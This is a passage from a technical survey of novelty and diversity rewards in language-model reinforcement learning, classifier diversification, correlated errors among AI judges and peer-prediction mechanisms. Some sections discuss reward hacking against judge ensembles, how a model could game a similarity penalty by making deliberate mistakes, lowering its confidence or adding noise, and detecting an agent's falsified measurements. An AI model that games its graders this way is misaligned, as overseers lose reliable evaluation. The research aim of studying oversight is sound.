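The reward explains the jump into nonsense better than the repetition, because repeating the same fragments should make a message more similar to the previous two rounds and so lower its reward. The model probably kept repeating itself because the code only compares six candidates from the current model. Once all six are similar nonsense, the comparison gives the model little indication of how to return to coherent language. The KL penalty was evidently too weak to prevent this. Kong and colleagues tested one version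 of the reward on one model, and acknowledge that other rewards or stronger safeguards may behave differently.

The experiment also can't show what a mutual information reward would have done, because Kong and colleagues trained the three runs separately with a reward that never compared them. The differences between runs were a by-product. But a classifier could easily learn to recognise each run from the fragments it produced most often. If the runs had been three agents with an identity reward, this nonsense could have earned close to the maximum of $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits.

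Identity information can also be high when a conversation is coherent but narrow. Kong and colleagues had a classifier guess which of the five models had written each round in the 1,000-round conversations without diversity training. It gave the correct model an average probability of 0.89, compared with 0.20 for random guessing. The models remained recognisable even though each discussed fewer topics, so rewarding identity information would have given them little incentive to broaden the conversation.

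## Novelty rewards kept subordinate to majority vote or correctness

The conversation reward that led to nonsense depended only on distance. A more cautious design ranks answers by another signal first and uses novelty only to decide between answers of equal rank. That signal can be correctness, a quality score or, when there is no answer key, agreement with the model's majority vote, which is the answer it gives most often.

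### The majority answer as a label

Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL), a method from 2025, trains a model on questions without known answers. The model writes 64 solutions to each question, and the code treats the most common final answer as the label. Solutions that match the label get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of the 64 solutions.

This makes the most common answer more common, whether or not it is right. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 50% of the time, the correct answer 40% of the time and something else in the remaining 10%. With one adjustable score per answer, as in the earlier example of methods A and B, a step of size 1 raises the wrong answer to 60% and lowers the correct one to 31%. The correct answer's chance of winning a vote of 64 samples falls from about one in five to less than one in a hundred. *On the Reliability of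 Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates errors that occur because the model's most likely answer is wrong from errors due to chance in sampling. Drawing more samples removes only the sampling errors.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that rewards based on a model's own agreement or confidence sharpen its initial distribution, which helps if the answers it gives most often are usually right. In their experiments, performance rose and then fell with every such method, although small training sets avoided the collapse even when the model's most frequent initial answers were all wrong. According to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the share of majority answers that are wrong rises sharply with problem difficulty, so majority-vote labels are least reliable on the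 problems where the model has most to learn.

Average accuracy can rise while a model gets worse at many individual problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems during TTRL. Across three models and two benchmarks, performance fell on 21.6% of problems, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. For the weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B, performance fell on 53.8% of the problems in MATH-500 (500 competition problems), even though its pass@1 on that benchmark rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. On the problems that ended badly, the correct answer won about 58% of votes early in training and almost none by the end. Some of that decline is expected because these problems were selected for ending badly, but the selection doesn't explain why so few problems went from unsolved to solved.

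### How EVOL-RL scores a solution

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, keep the majority vote and add novelty underneath it. Their method, EVOL-RL, turns the reasoning in each solution into an embedding and computes

$$u_i = 1 - \big(\alpha\,\bar{s}_i + (1-\alpha)\,m_i\big), \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

where $\bar{s}_i$ is the solution's average similarity to others on the same side of the vote, and $m_i$ is its highest similarity to any other solution. The code then rescales $u_i$ separately within the majority and the minority, so that the least novel solution on each side gets $\tilde{u}_i = 0$ and the most novel gets 1. The reward is

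$$r_i = \begin{cases} 0.5 + 0.5\,\tilde{u}_i & \text{in the majority}\\ -1 + 0.5\,\tilde{u}_i & \text{in the minority}\\ -1 & \text{without a valid numerical answer}\end{cases}$$

Majority solutions therefore earn between 0.5 and 1, and minority solutions between −1 and −0.5.

Suppose eight solutions give the answers 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 15, 15 and 9. Solutions A, B and C are near-copies, and so are F and G. With invented but consistent similarities, the calculation gives:

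| Solution | Answer | $\bar{s}_i$ | $m_i$ | $u_i$ | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with the vote alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 12 | 0.825 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.50 | +0.56 | +0.77 |
| D | 12 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.70 | +0.82 | +0.77 |
| E | 12 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | +1.23 | +0.77 |
| F, G | 15 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 | −1.00 | −1.46 | −1.29 |
| H | 9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.79 | −1.29 |

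H is the most novel of the eight but still earns less than every solution in the majority. If 9 is the correct answer, training makes H less probable, though by less than the vote alone would. If 15 is correct, EVOL-RL penalizes F and G more than the vote alone would, because they resemble each other. Zhou and colleagues intend this to penalize common mistakes, but the solutions in a correct minority may well be similar too.

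As with other diversity bonuses under GRPO, this reward can still penalize correct solutions when the whole group agrees. If all eight solutions give the same answer, the least novel earns 0.5 and the most novel earns 1, however slight the difference between them. The least novel solutions therefore get negative advantages even if they are correct.

EVOL-RL also uses an entropy bonus, which keeps the model's choice of words from becoming too predictable, and a looser upper limit on each update, which lets rare, high-reward solutions gain probability faster.

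### Results and ablations

Zhou and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on three sets of problems without labels. Averaged over five benchmarks, EVOL-RL beat TTRL by 5.3 points in pass@1 and 11.8 points in pass@16. For the 4B model trained on MATH-500, they also compared it with three other label-free methods. EMPO rewards a solution by the share of samples that agree with it in meaning, Co-Reward also takes a vote on a rephrased question, and ECHO uses entropy and confidence. The results were:

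| Method | MATH-500 pass@1 | AIME24 pass@1 | AIME25 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@16 | AIME24 pass@16 | AIME25 pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.4% | 10.0% | 5.5% | 89.6% | 32.4% | 30.0% |
| TTRL | 79.3% | 10.0% | 7.2% | 83.2% | 28.0% | 29.9% |
| EMPO | 79.9% | 11.8% | 9.5% | 88.9% | 31.6% | 26.3% |
| Co-Reward | 77.6% | 13.6% | 10.5% | 89.2% | 25.9% | 30.3% |
| ECHO | 78.5% | 10.6% | 10.5% | 86.4% | 30.6% | 31.7% |
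| EVOL-RL | 79.8% | 19.0% | 16.1% | 93.8% | 43.2% | 41.9% |

EVOL-RL beats its rivals only in pass@16 on MATH-500, where the model had trained on the test questions. On the two sets it hadn't seen, both measures improved substantially. The rival methods shared one protocol and were not tuned separately, which may have held them back. In a shorter run on a 35-billion-parameter model, the advantage in pass@16 was only 2.2 to 3.5 points.

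The novelty reward's contribution to this gain depends on the training set. After training on MATH-500, removing the novelty reward cut pass@16 on AIME24 from 43.2% to 27.0%, the largest loss in the ablation. After training on the 30 problems of AIME24, removing the novelty reward cut pass@16 on AIME25 from 42.0% to 37.4%, while removing the entropy bonus cut the score to 27.8%. Some of the gain could also come from longer reasoning, since EVOL-RL's average solution grew from 593 to 1,983 tokens between steps 40 and 105 of one run, while TTRL's shrank slightly.

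The clearest evidence for keeping novelty subordinate comes from widening the bands. Zhou and colleagues replaced the 0.5 in front of $\tilde{u}_i$ with a weight $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Majority band | Minority band | MATH-500 pass@1 | AIME24 pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −1 | 79.3% | 27.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | −1 to −0.5 | 79.8% | 43.2% |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | −1 to 0 | 77.4% | 35.7% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 to 2 | −1 to 0.5 | 59.6% | 24.0% |
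| 2 | 0.5 to 2.5 | −1 to 1 | 36.4% | 16.4% |

At a weight of 1.5, pass@1 on MATH-500 is already below the untrained model's 67.4%, although no minority solution can yet outscore a majority one. In the example with eight solutions, H would earn 0.5 at this weight, the same as A, B and C, and its advantage would turn positive. Keeping the bands in order is therefore not enough, and the gap between them must also be large compared with their width.

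### When the majority is wrong

EVOL-RL's preference for varied solutions could keep a correct answer among the model's samples until it wins the vote. To test this, Zhou and colleagues took the questions on which the majority was wrong and measured how often at least one sampled solution was right. Between steps 40 and 105, the share fell from 45.1% to 38.3% with TTRL and rose from 45.3% to 55.5% with EVOL-RL. Over the whole run of 180 steps, it fell from 46.6% to 34.4% with TTRL and barely changed with EVOL-RL, from 50.1% to 50.9%. EVOL-RL is therefore better described as preserving correct alternatives than as multiplying them. The set of questions with a wrong majority also changes as the model learns, so the percentages at different steps don't cover the same questions.

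Majority-vote accuracy on AIME25 kept rising after TTRL's had levelled off, so some wrong majorities were evidently overturned. But Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed. Their theorem doesn't cover wrong majorities. It shows that a small enough reward for difference leaves all the probability on correct solutions and some on every correct method, but it assumes that correct solutions can be identified during training and that different methods are farther apart than two versions of one method.

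Lin and colleagues reward minority answers more directly. A minority answer with at least a quarter of the votes earns a small positive reward, but only while the question's majority answer is still changing often from step to step. Adding only this reward to TTRL raised average pass@1 over four benchmarks by 3.5 points for Llama-3.2-3B and by just under 2 points for two Qwen models. The reward would protect the correct answer in the example where it has 40% of the votes, but not a solution like H, whose answer no other solution shares.

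### Novelty among correct answers

An answer key removes the risk of reinforcing a wrong majority. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, reward novelty only in correct solutions. The bonus is 1 minus the solution's highest similarity to other solutions in the group or to recent correct ones for the same question. The code adds it after GRPO has normalised the correctness rewards:

$$A_i^{\text{final}} = A_i + \gamma\, r_i^{\text{novelty}}$$

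If every solution is correct, $A_i$ is zero and a near-copy gets an advantage close to zero, whereas EVOL-RL would give it a negative advantage. A tiny difference also stays tiny, because the bonus is not divided by the group's standard deviation.

ExTra raised the small model Qwen3-1.7B's average pass@1 over six mathematics benchmarks from 47.1% with plain GRPO to 52.0%, and its pass@16 from 66.4% to 73.2%. The full method also restarts failed problems from promising partial solutions. The novelty bonus alone raised the two scores by 4.0 and 4.2 points. On a second small model, the full method gained only 1.0 and 2.6 points. Raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 5 lowered the full method's scores to 41.6% and 60.9%, both below plain GRPO, so a large bonus can reduce accuracy even when only correct answers receive it. This may be because an unusual method can reach the right answer once and still be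 unreliable.

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, also use true correctness as the main reward, but their bonus can go to wrong answers. A final answer the model has given $N$ times before earns a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$, so rarer answers earn more. The plain version helped the model solve more training questions but didn't consistently improve test results, perhaps because it sent the model back to answers already known to be wrong. Versions that also penalise frequent answers did better. Song and colleagues switch the bonus off when a whole batch is correct. They also exclude the final answer from the update, so that the model can't collect the bonus by writing an unusual number after the same reasoning.

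### Novelty against a frozen model

EVOL-RL and ExTra compare solutions with the model's own recent output, so what counts as novel changes during training. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a fixed reference, the model before reinforcement learning. A solution's novelty is the average of $-\log Q$ over its 100 least expected tokens, where $Q$ is a token's probability under the frozen model. Averaging over all its roughly 25,000 tokens would hide the differences between solutions, because most tokens are predictable.

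Only correct solutions qualify for this bonus, so random words can't earn it. The code standardises the novelty scores among the correct solutions to each question, clips them at ±2 and multiplies them by 0.1, so novelty can change a reward by at most 0.2. If all the solutions use the same unusual method, their novelty scores are about the same and none gains much.

Maniparambil and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles and tested it on 100 hard mathematics problems. The bonus raised pass@32 from 29% to 36%, while pass@1 hardly changed (2.8% against 3.2%). The model also went back to proposing hypotheses and abandoning failed approaches, which it had mostly stopped doing under ordinary training. But the two versions solved 20 of the same problems. Each also solved some that the other missed, 16 with the bonus and 9 without it, a difference that could easily be chance.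 On the training puzzles, accuracy on one type, Bridges, was 46.0% with the bonus and 79.5% without it, although two of the other three types improved.

### Tasks with no checkable answer

A majority vote needs answers that a program can compare, and He and colleagues note that many general tasks have no suitable criterion for voting. For example, a program can check whether two solutions both end in 12, but it can't match two good short stories that way. For such tasks, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model, a network trained to score answers by quality. Its method, Darling, multiplies each answer's score by the fraction of the other answers that a classifier judges to differ from it in meaning.

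On mathematics problems, where quality is 1 or 0, multiplying novelty by quality keeps novelty strictly subordinate because a wrong answer gets no reward. Darling beat plain GRPO on these problems by 3.5 points in pass@1 and 7.6 in pass@128 for a 4B model, and by 1.9 and 10.2 for a 14B model. When the researchers counted unusual word sequences to measure novelty instead of using the classifier, the model gained reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

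With graded quality scores, quality no longer takes strict priority over diversity. An answer with a quality of 0.9 and a diversity of 0.3 gets a reward of 0.27, while a unique answer with a quality of 0.5 gets 0.5. Darling still outperformed GRPO in the reported results. After training Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 user prompts, Darling won 55.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions with GPT-4o as the judge, against 48.7% for GRPO. The number of distinct answers on a diversity benchmark fell from 5.28 to 2.08 with GRPO but was 5.49 with Darling. The diversity result is weaker evidence because Darling's classifier was trained on the same human labels as the benchmark's own classifier. The model may partly have learned to produce what such classifiers label as different, as the mathematics model did with its AI judge.

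A designer could restore the priority of quality over novelty by putting answers above a quality threshold in one band and the rest in another. This would stop the model from trading quality, as measured by the reward model, for novelty. It wouldn't help if the reward model overrates a certain kind of bad answer, since the novelty reward would then encourage the model to find more varieties of it. With a majority vote, a correct answer that only one solution reaches always earns less than the popular mistake. Letting several different models vote would help only to the extent that they don't share the mistake.

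## Penalising agreement between classifiers and between AI judges

A vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share, so it would help to train classifiers that fail on different questions. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) trained classifiers with a penalty on the mutual information between each classifier's predictions and those of the others.

### Two rules that fit the same photographs

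The DivDis method is for training data that more than one rule explains. In its running example, every cow in the labelled photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a classifier that uses only the background labels every photograph correctly. Similarly, many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the drain that treats it, and a classifier that learns to detect the drain will miss untreated patients. Training several networks independently doesn't solve this, because they all tend to learn the easiest rule.

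DivDis also needs unlabelled photographs in which some animals appear on the "wrong" background. One network extracts features from each photograph, and several small classifiers, called heads, predict a label from them. Training minimises

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{xent}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i\neq j} I(\hat{y}_i;\hat{y}_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{KL}\big(p(\hat{y}_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{xent}}$ is the usual classification loss, which trains every head $f_i$ to fit the labelled photographs. The mutual information is between two heads' predictions $\hat{y}_i$ and $\hat{y}_j$ on the unlabelled photographs, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. With two labels, a pair of heads has only four combinations of predictions, so the code can estimate their probabilities directly from a batch. It doesn't need a critic, which avoids the danger of penalising a lower bound.

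Lee and colleagues chose mutual information over plain disagreement because a head that always gives the opposite of another head's answer relies on the same features. Suppose the unlabelled set has equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. A head that recognises animals and one that recognises backgrounds agree on half the photographs, and the mutual information between their answers is zero. For two heads that both recognise animals, it is 1 bit.

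A head could also reduce its dependence to zero by labelling every unlabelled photograph "cow". The last term of the loss prevents this by comparing how often the head uses each label with the frequencies $p(y)$ that the designer expects. If the designer expects half the photographs to show cows, the penalty is 1 bit for a head that always answers "cow" and zero for one that answers "cow" half the time.

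After training, the designer labels a few of the photographs on which the heads differ most (16 in most of the experiments) and keeps the head that gets the most right. In the example, one photograph of a cow on sand would be enough.

On a set of bird photographs where the labelled birds always matched their backgrounds, DivDis with two heads was right 82.4% of the time on its worst combination of bird and background. An ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%. Choosing the better member of that ensemble raised this only to 36.0%, so the gain came from training the heads to differ. DivDis also scored 90.4% on tumour images from a hospital absent from the labelled data, against 86.7% for the best of five other methods. It did much worse on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, scoring 55.0% on the worst group. JTT, an earlier method, scored 81.1% on that group when tuned on the group's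 accuracy, but only 40.6% when tuned on average accuracy.

### Dependence on the unlabelled data

The four equal groups of photographs were a convenient assumption. If only 10% of the unlabelled photographs show an animal on the wrong background, the animal head and the background head agree on the other 90%, and their dependence is 0.531 bits even though both work perfectly. To bring the dependence to zero, the heads would have to disagree on another 40% of the photographs, where both rules give the same label. The same conflict arises when accurate agents have to agree.

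In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023), Benoit, Jiang and colleagues tested this on images that join a handwritten digit to a picture of a car or truck. They compared the DivDis loss with that of *Agree to Disagree* (2022), which penalises classifiers whenever they agree. The DivDis loss worked best when digit and vehicle were unrelated in the unlabelled images, and the agreement penalty when they always conflicted. With other mixtures of unlabelled images, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points for each method. Training more than two classifiers brought no meaningful improvement, even on the assumption that the designer would always select the best one.

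In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) have the designer set a minimum "mix rate", the share of unlabelled inputs on which the rules should give different answers. If the minimum is 10%, their code finds the 10% of inputs on which the heads are already most likely to disagree, and trains the heads to disagree confidently on those. The heads can agree on the rest. As long as the minimum isn't above the true rate, the correct pair of rules has the lowest possible loss. The DivDis loss has this property only when the rules are independent on the unlabelled data.

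ACE's accuracy still depends on the minimum the designer chooses. Across six datasets, ACE with a minimum of 10% beat the other methods when the true rate was 10%, but lost accuracy as the true rate rose. With a minimum of 50%, it did best at true rates of 50% and above, and poorly at lower rates. Daniels and colleagues suggest raising the minimum until the loss on held-out data worsens noticeably, but they used the true answers to decide how much worsening to allow.

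ACE was also tested on language models, to see whether a classifier can detect tampering with measurements. Each case comes with measurements that suggest a good outcome, but an agent may have falsified them. The classifier trains on cases with trustworthy measurements and then has to separate real successes from fake ones. ACE beat DivDis, and both beat the simplest methods, but a method that looks directly for evidence of tampering outperformed them on both datasets.

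Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that heads can still satisfy the ACE loss by disagreeing because of unrelated features, provided that they fit the labelled data. In the cow example, one head could learn to use the brightness of the sky in the unlabelled photographs, which would produce disagreement but not an animal classifier.

*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) removes the need for a separate unlabelled set when training with a diversity loss, and *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) claims large benefits without the assumptions of earlier methods. Some tasks have no single correct label because people disagree about the answer. For these, *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) found that whether to preserve or suppress disagreement between classifiers depends on how the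 human annotators disagree.

### Measuring whether two models make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use language models to grade other models' answers and to label their training data. A grader that shares a model's mistakes won't catch them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this overlap with Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA):

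$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that two models choose the same option if each picks at random according to its own probabilities. For each question, the code multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds the products, and then it averages over the questions. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If every question has $m$ options and the models give the correct one average probabilities of $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$, then

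$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar{p}_1\bar{p}_2 + \frac{(1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)}{m-1}$$

For example, suppose two models each answer 8 of 10 four-option questions correctly and are always certain of their answers. Then $c_{\text{exp}} = 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653$, and CAPA depends on how their mistakes relate:

| The second model's mistakes | Observed agreement | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions, same wrong options | 1.0 | 1.00 |
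| Same questions, different wrong options | 0.8 | 0.42 |
| Different questions | 0.6 | −0.15 |

Geirhos and colleagues' error consistency is 1 for both of the top rows because it measures only whether each model is right. Calculating CAPA's observed agreement requires no answer key, but CAPA also requires the models' average probability on the correct option, which normally comes from labelled questions.

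### Judges and supervisors that resemble the model

Goel and colleagues had nine language models mark 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. The same models also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, which gave their true accuracy and their CAPA with each judge.

Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, at 51% compared with 41% for the small Qwen model.

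Part of the correlation arises because more accurate models are also more similar to capable judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and were generally lower for larger judges. Shared mistakes could explain the remaining effect without any preference for a familiar style. A judge without an answer key relies on its own beliefs, so if it shares a model's mistake, it will probably mark that mistake as correct. Excluding a judge's own answers from a ranking therefore doesn't make the ranking fair.

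Similarity also matters when one model trains another. In weak-to-strong training, a larger model trains on labels from a smaller one and often outperforms this supervisor. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets, the larger model gained more on tasks where its CAPA with the supervisor was lower. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the two models' different knowledge, which training can combine. They compared existing models rather than varying the similarity of one pair, so other differences between the tasks may explain part of the relationship.

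They also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, in line with *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues' study of more than 350 models. If the trend continues, judges will share more of the mistakes they are supposed to catch, and those mistakes will become harder for people to find.

### How many independent opinions thirty models provide

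Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, estimate how much correlated errors reduce the value of a large team. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions requiring a rough numerical estimate, using 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They measured each error in powers of ten and split it into the model's average error on that question, which remains however often the model answers, and the variation between attempts, which averaging can remove.

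If any two answers have errors with a correlation of $\rho$ across the questions, $N$ answers carry as much information as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For answers from different models, $\rho$ was 0.591, so 30 answers are worth $30/(1 + 29 \times 0.591) = 1.65$ independent answers. Even an unlimited number would be worth only $1/0.591 = 1.69$. Repeated answers from one model had a correlation of 0.906, which makes 30 of them worth 1.10.

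The figure of 1.65 is specific to these questions and models. The questions were hard, and single answers came within about a factor of three of the truth only 12% to 34% of the time. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this pattern explained a median of only 17% of the persistent error. Some of the correlation may come from errors in the answer key, although removing suspicious questions made little difference. Unlike Kim and colleagues, Fortuna and Bertalanič didn't find clearly higher correlations among related models.

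Actual teams improved as little as the formula suggests. Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, but would have reduced it by 74% to 79% if the answers had no persistent error. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams made up of each model alone, but none of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly better than the best single-model team. When team members debated their answers for three rounds, the spread of answers fell by 93% but the persistent error hardly changed.

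Turkmen and colleagues derive a similar limit for yes/no questions. In their model, each question has a hidden difficulty that affects every language model, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the hidden scores that determine whether each one errs. For models with accuracy $\alpha$, the error rate of an unlimited panel approaches

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below $z$. With 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.5, the panel is still wrong 11.7% of the time, because some questions are hard enough to mislead most of its members. With a correlation of 0.25, the limit is 4.6%.

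A combination of models can beat its best member if the designer learns how to weight them. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for the probabilities of various events. He trained two weighting methods on 160 older questions and tested them on 94 questions whose answers became known after all the models' training data ended. Both methods had lower squared error than every individual model and than simple averages, though 94 questions is a small test. This doesn't contradict Fortuna and Bertalanič's limit, which applies to rules that combine only the models' answers, because Douven's weights also use the outcomes of past questions.

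### An error that every judge shares

A designer might hope to find a panel's mistakes by looking for answers on which the judges disagree. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why this misses the mistakes that they have in common. After calibration, the scores that $J$ judges give an answer are

$$r_j = q + b_j + e_j$$

where $q$ is the answer's true quality, $b_j$ is how much judge $j$ overrates every answer to that prompt, and $e_j$ is its error on this particular answer. If three judges score an answer of quality 5 as 4, 5 and 6, their disagreement is obvious but their average is right. If they all give it 8, there is no disagreement and the average is 3 points too high.

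Judges' scores can't reveal an error that all the judges share, just as agents' answers can't reveal an error that all the agents share. If three judges each give an answer 8, its quality may really be 8, or all three may have misjudged it by the same amount. In Afrin and Shihab's proof, adding any amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged.

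This matters more when someone searches for high scores. Suppose a model writes $K$ answers and the designer keeps the one with the highest average score. If the errors have no heavier tails than a bell curve and there is no general overrating, the chosen answer's expected overrating is at most

$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

where $v$ is the variance of the panel's average error for a bell-curve model. Five judges whose errors each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 have $v = 0.6$. For 16 answers, the bound is 1.82 points, compared with 1.05 if the judges' errors are independent. With the same correlation, an unlimited panel would reduce it only to 1.67. Searching 1,000 answers with the five judges raises it to 2.88.

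These are upper limits, so the actual overrating can be smaller. During reinforcement learning, the model also changes its answers in response to earlier scores. Afrin and Shihab's guarantee covers a limited search of this kind only if the judges' errors remain equally well behaved on the new answers, and gaming a judge would undermine that condition.

Finding a shared error requires evidence from outside the panel, such as a program that checks the answer. A single stronger judge isn't enough, because its mistakes look like errors that the whole panel shares. Two outside checks with unrelated errors solve this problem in the analysis by Afrin and Shihab, who recommend checks that work differently, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge, rather than two closely related language models.

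### Training against a similarity score

Goel and colleagues use CAPA to compare models, not to train them to be less alike. ACE and DivDis did train language models to disagree, but those models had 350 million and 1 billion parameters, and the losses measured disagreement between heads rather than CAPA. Their results are weak evidence about how a large judge would respond to a CAPA penalty, but CAPA's formula suggests several ways to game such a penalty.

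The penalty could encourage mistakes. In the ten-question example, a second model that makes no mistakes has a CAPA of 0 with the first. One that misses two different questions scores −0.15, and one that is right only on the two questions the first model misses scores −0.27. If the reward keeps rising as CAPA falls, a model is rewarded for being wrong wherever its partner is right. The designer could avoid this by penalising only CAPA values above zero.

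Models could also lower CAPA by becoming less confident. Two copies that always choose the same options with certainty, and are right on 8 of the 10 questions, have a CAPA of 1. If both still prefer the same options, including the wrong ones, but give them a probability of only 60% and divide the rest equally among the other three, CAPA falls to 0.11. A reward for assigning high probability to correct answers would discourage this, but the designer would have to balance it against the penalty.

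Penalising the correlation between judges' errors has a similar weakness, because judges can lower the correlation by adding random noise to their scores. Suppose five judges have a shared error with a variance of 1, plus individual errors with a variance of 1 each. The correlation is 0.5, the effective number of independent judges is 1.67, and the panel's average score has an error variance of 1.2. If each judge adds enough noise to raise its individual variance to 4, the correlation falls to 0.2 and the effective number rises to 2.78. But the error variance of the average also rises, to 1.8, and the shared error is unchanged. Fortuna and Bertalanič make the same point about degraded models, and count a change as reducing the persistent error only if that error falls and the team's answers improve.

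## Rewarding shared information to elicit honest reports

A penalty on correlation can reward judges for adding noise to their scores. Peer prediction instead rewards agents for the information that their reports share with other agents' reports, so adding noise lowers their reward. Researchers devised it for surveys, product reviews and peer grading, where nobody has an answer key.

### The Bayesian truth serum

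The simplest such payment, a fixed sum for matching another respondent, encourages people with unusual experiences to hide them. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which asks each respondent for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. The answer earns an information score:

$$\log\frac{\text{actual share of respondents giving this answer}}{\text{share that a randomly chosen respondent predicted}}$$

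The score is positive for answers that are more common than predicted, which is different from rewarding rare answers. Suppose a survey asks people whether they have ever texted while driving. Everyone knows that the true share is either 40% or 10%, and that the two are equally likely. People who have texted treat their own experience as evidence for the higher figure, so they expect 34% of others to say yes. People who haven't texted expect 22%. If everyone else is honest, the expected payments (in bits for the last two rows) are:

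| What earns the payment | Has texted, says yes | Has texted, says no | Has not texted, says no | Has not texted, says yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a random respondent | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| A rare answer, log(1/share) | 1.72 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 2.52 |
| A surprisingly common answer | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.03 | −0.48 |

Rewarding matching answers encourages everyone to say no, and rewarding rare ones has the opposite effect. Only the truth serum makes honesty the better choice both for people who have texted and for those who haven't. People who have texted know they are probably in the minority, but they still expect yes to be more common than the others predict.

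A second score rewards accurate predictions. The proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes infinitely many respondents who start with the same beliefs and whose experiences are independent once the true share is fixed. *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* reports that the method also improved honesty in online surveys where the researchers knew roughly how honest answers should be distributed.

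The same idea can be used to choose an answer rather than reward one. Prelec and two colleagues chose whichever answer was more popular than people had predicted, which can overturn a wrong majority. According to MIT News, this method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote on questions ranging from state capitals to medical diagnoses.

### Why garbling a report doesn't pay

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, explain the truth serum and several other schemes with a single argument. Let $S_1$ be agent 1's signal, meaning what it privately observed or believes, and let $X_1$ be its report. The designer pays agent 1 the mutual information between $X_1$ and another agent's report $X_2$. Agent 1 can only produce $X_1$ by processing $S_1$, so the data processing inequality gives

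$$I(X_1;X_2) \leq I(S_1;X_2)$$

Reporting the signal itself earns the right-hand side. No other strategy can earn more, whatever agent 2 does.

The argument uses only the inequality, so it also works for other measures that obey it. Take any convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$. The f-mutual information of $X$ and $Y$ is

$$MI^f(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\, f\!\left(\frac{P(x)P(y)}{P(x,y)}\right)$$

With $f(t) = -\log t$, this is ordinary mutual information. With $f(t) = \frac{1}{2}|t-1|$, it is total-variation mutual information, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between $P(x,y)$ and $P(x)P(y)$. (Kong and Schoenebeck leave out the half.) Determinant mutual information, which Kong introduced later, also obeys the inequality. For yes/no reports it is

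$$|P(\text{yes},\text{yes})\,P(\text{no},\text{no}) - P(\text{yes},\text{no})\,P(\text{no},\text{yes})|$$

Suppose two agents each believe yes on half the questions, and their beliefs match on 90% of them. Agent 1 is honest, and agent 2 chooses among four strategies:

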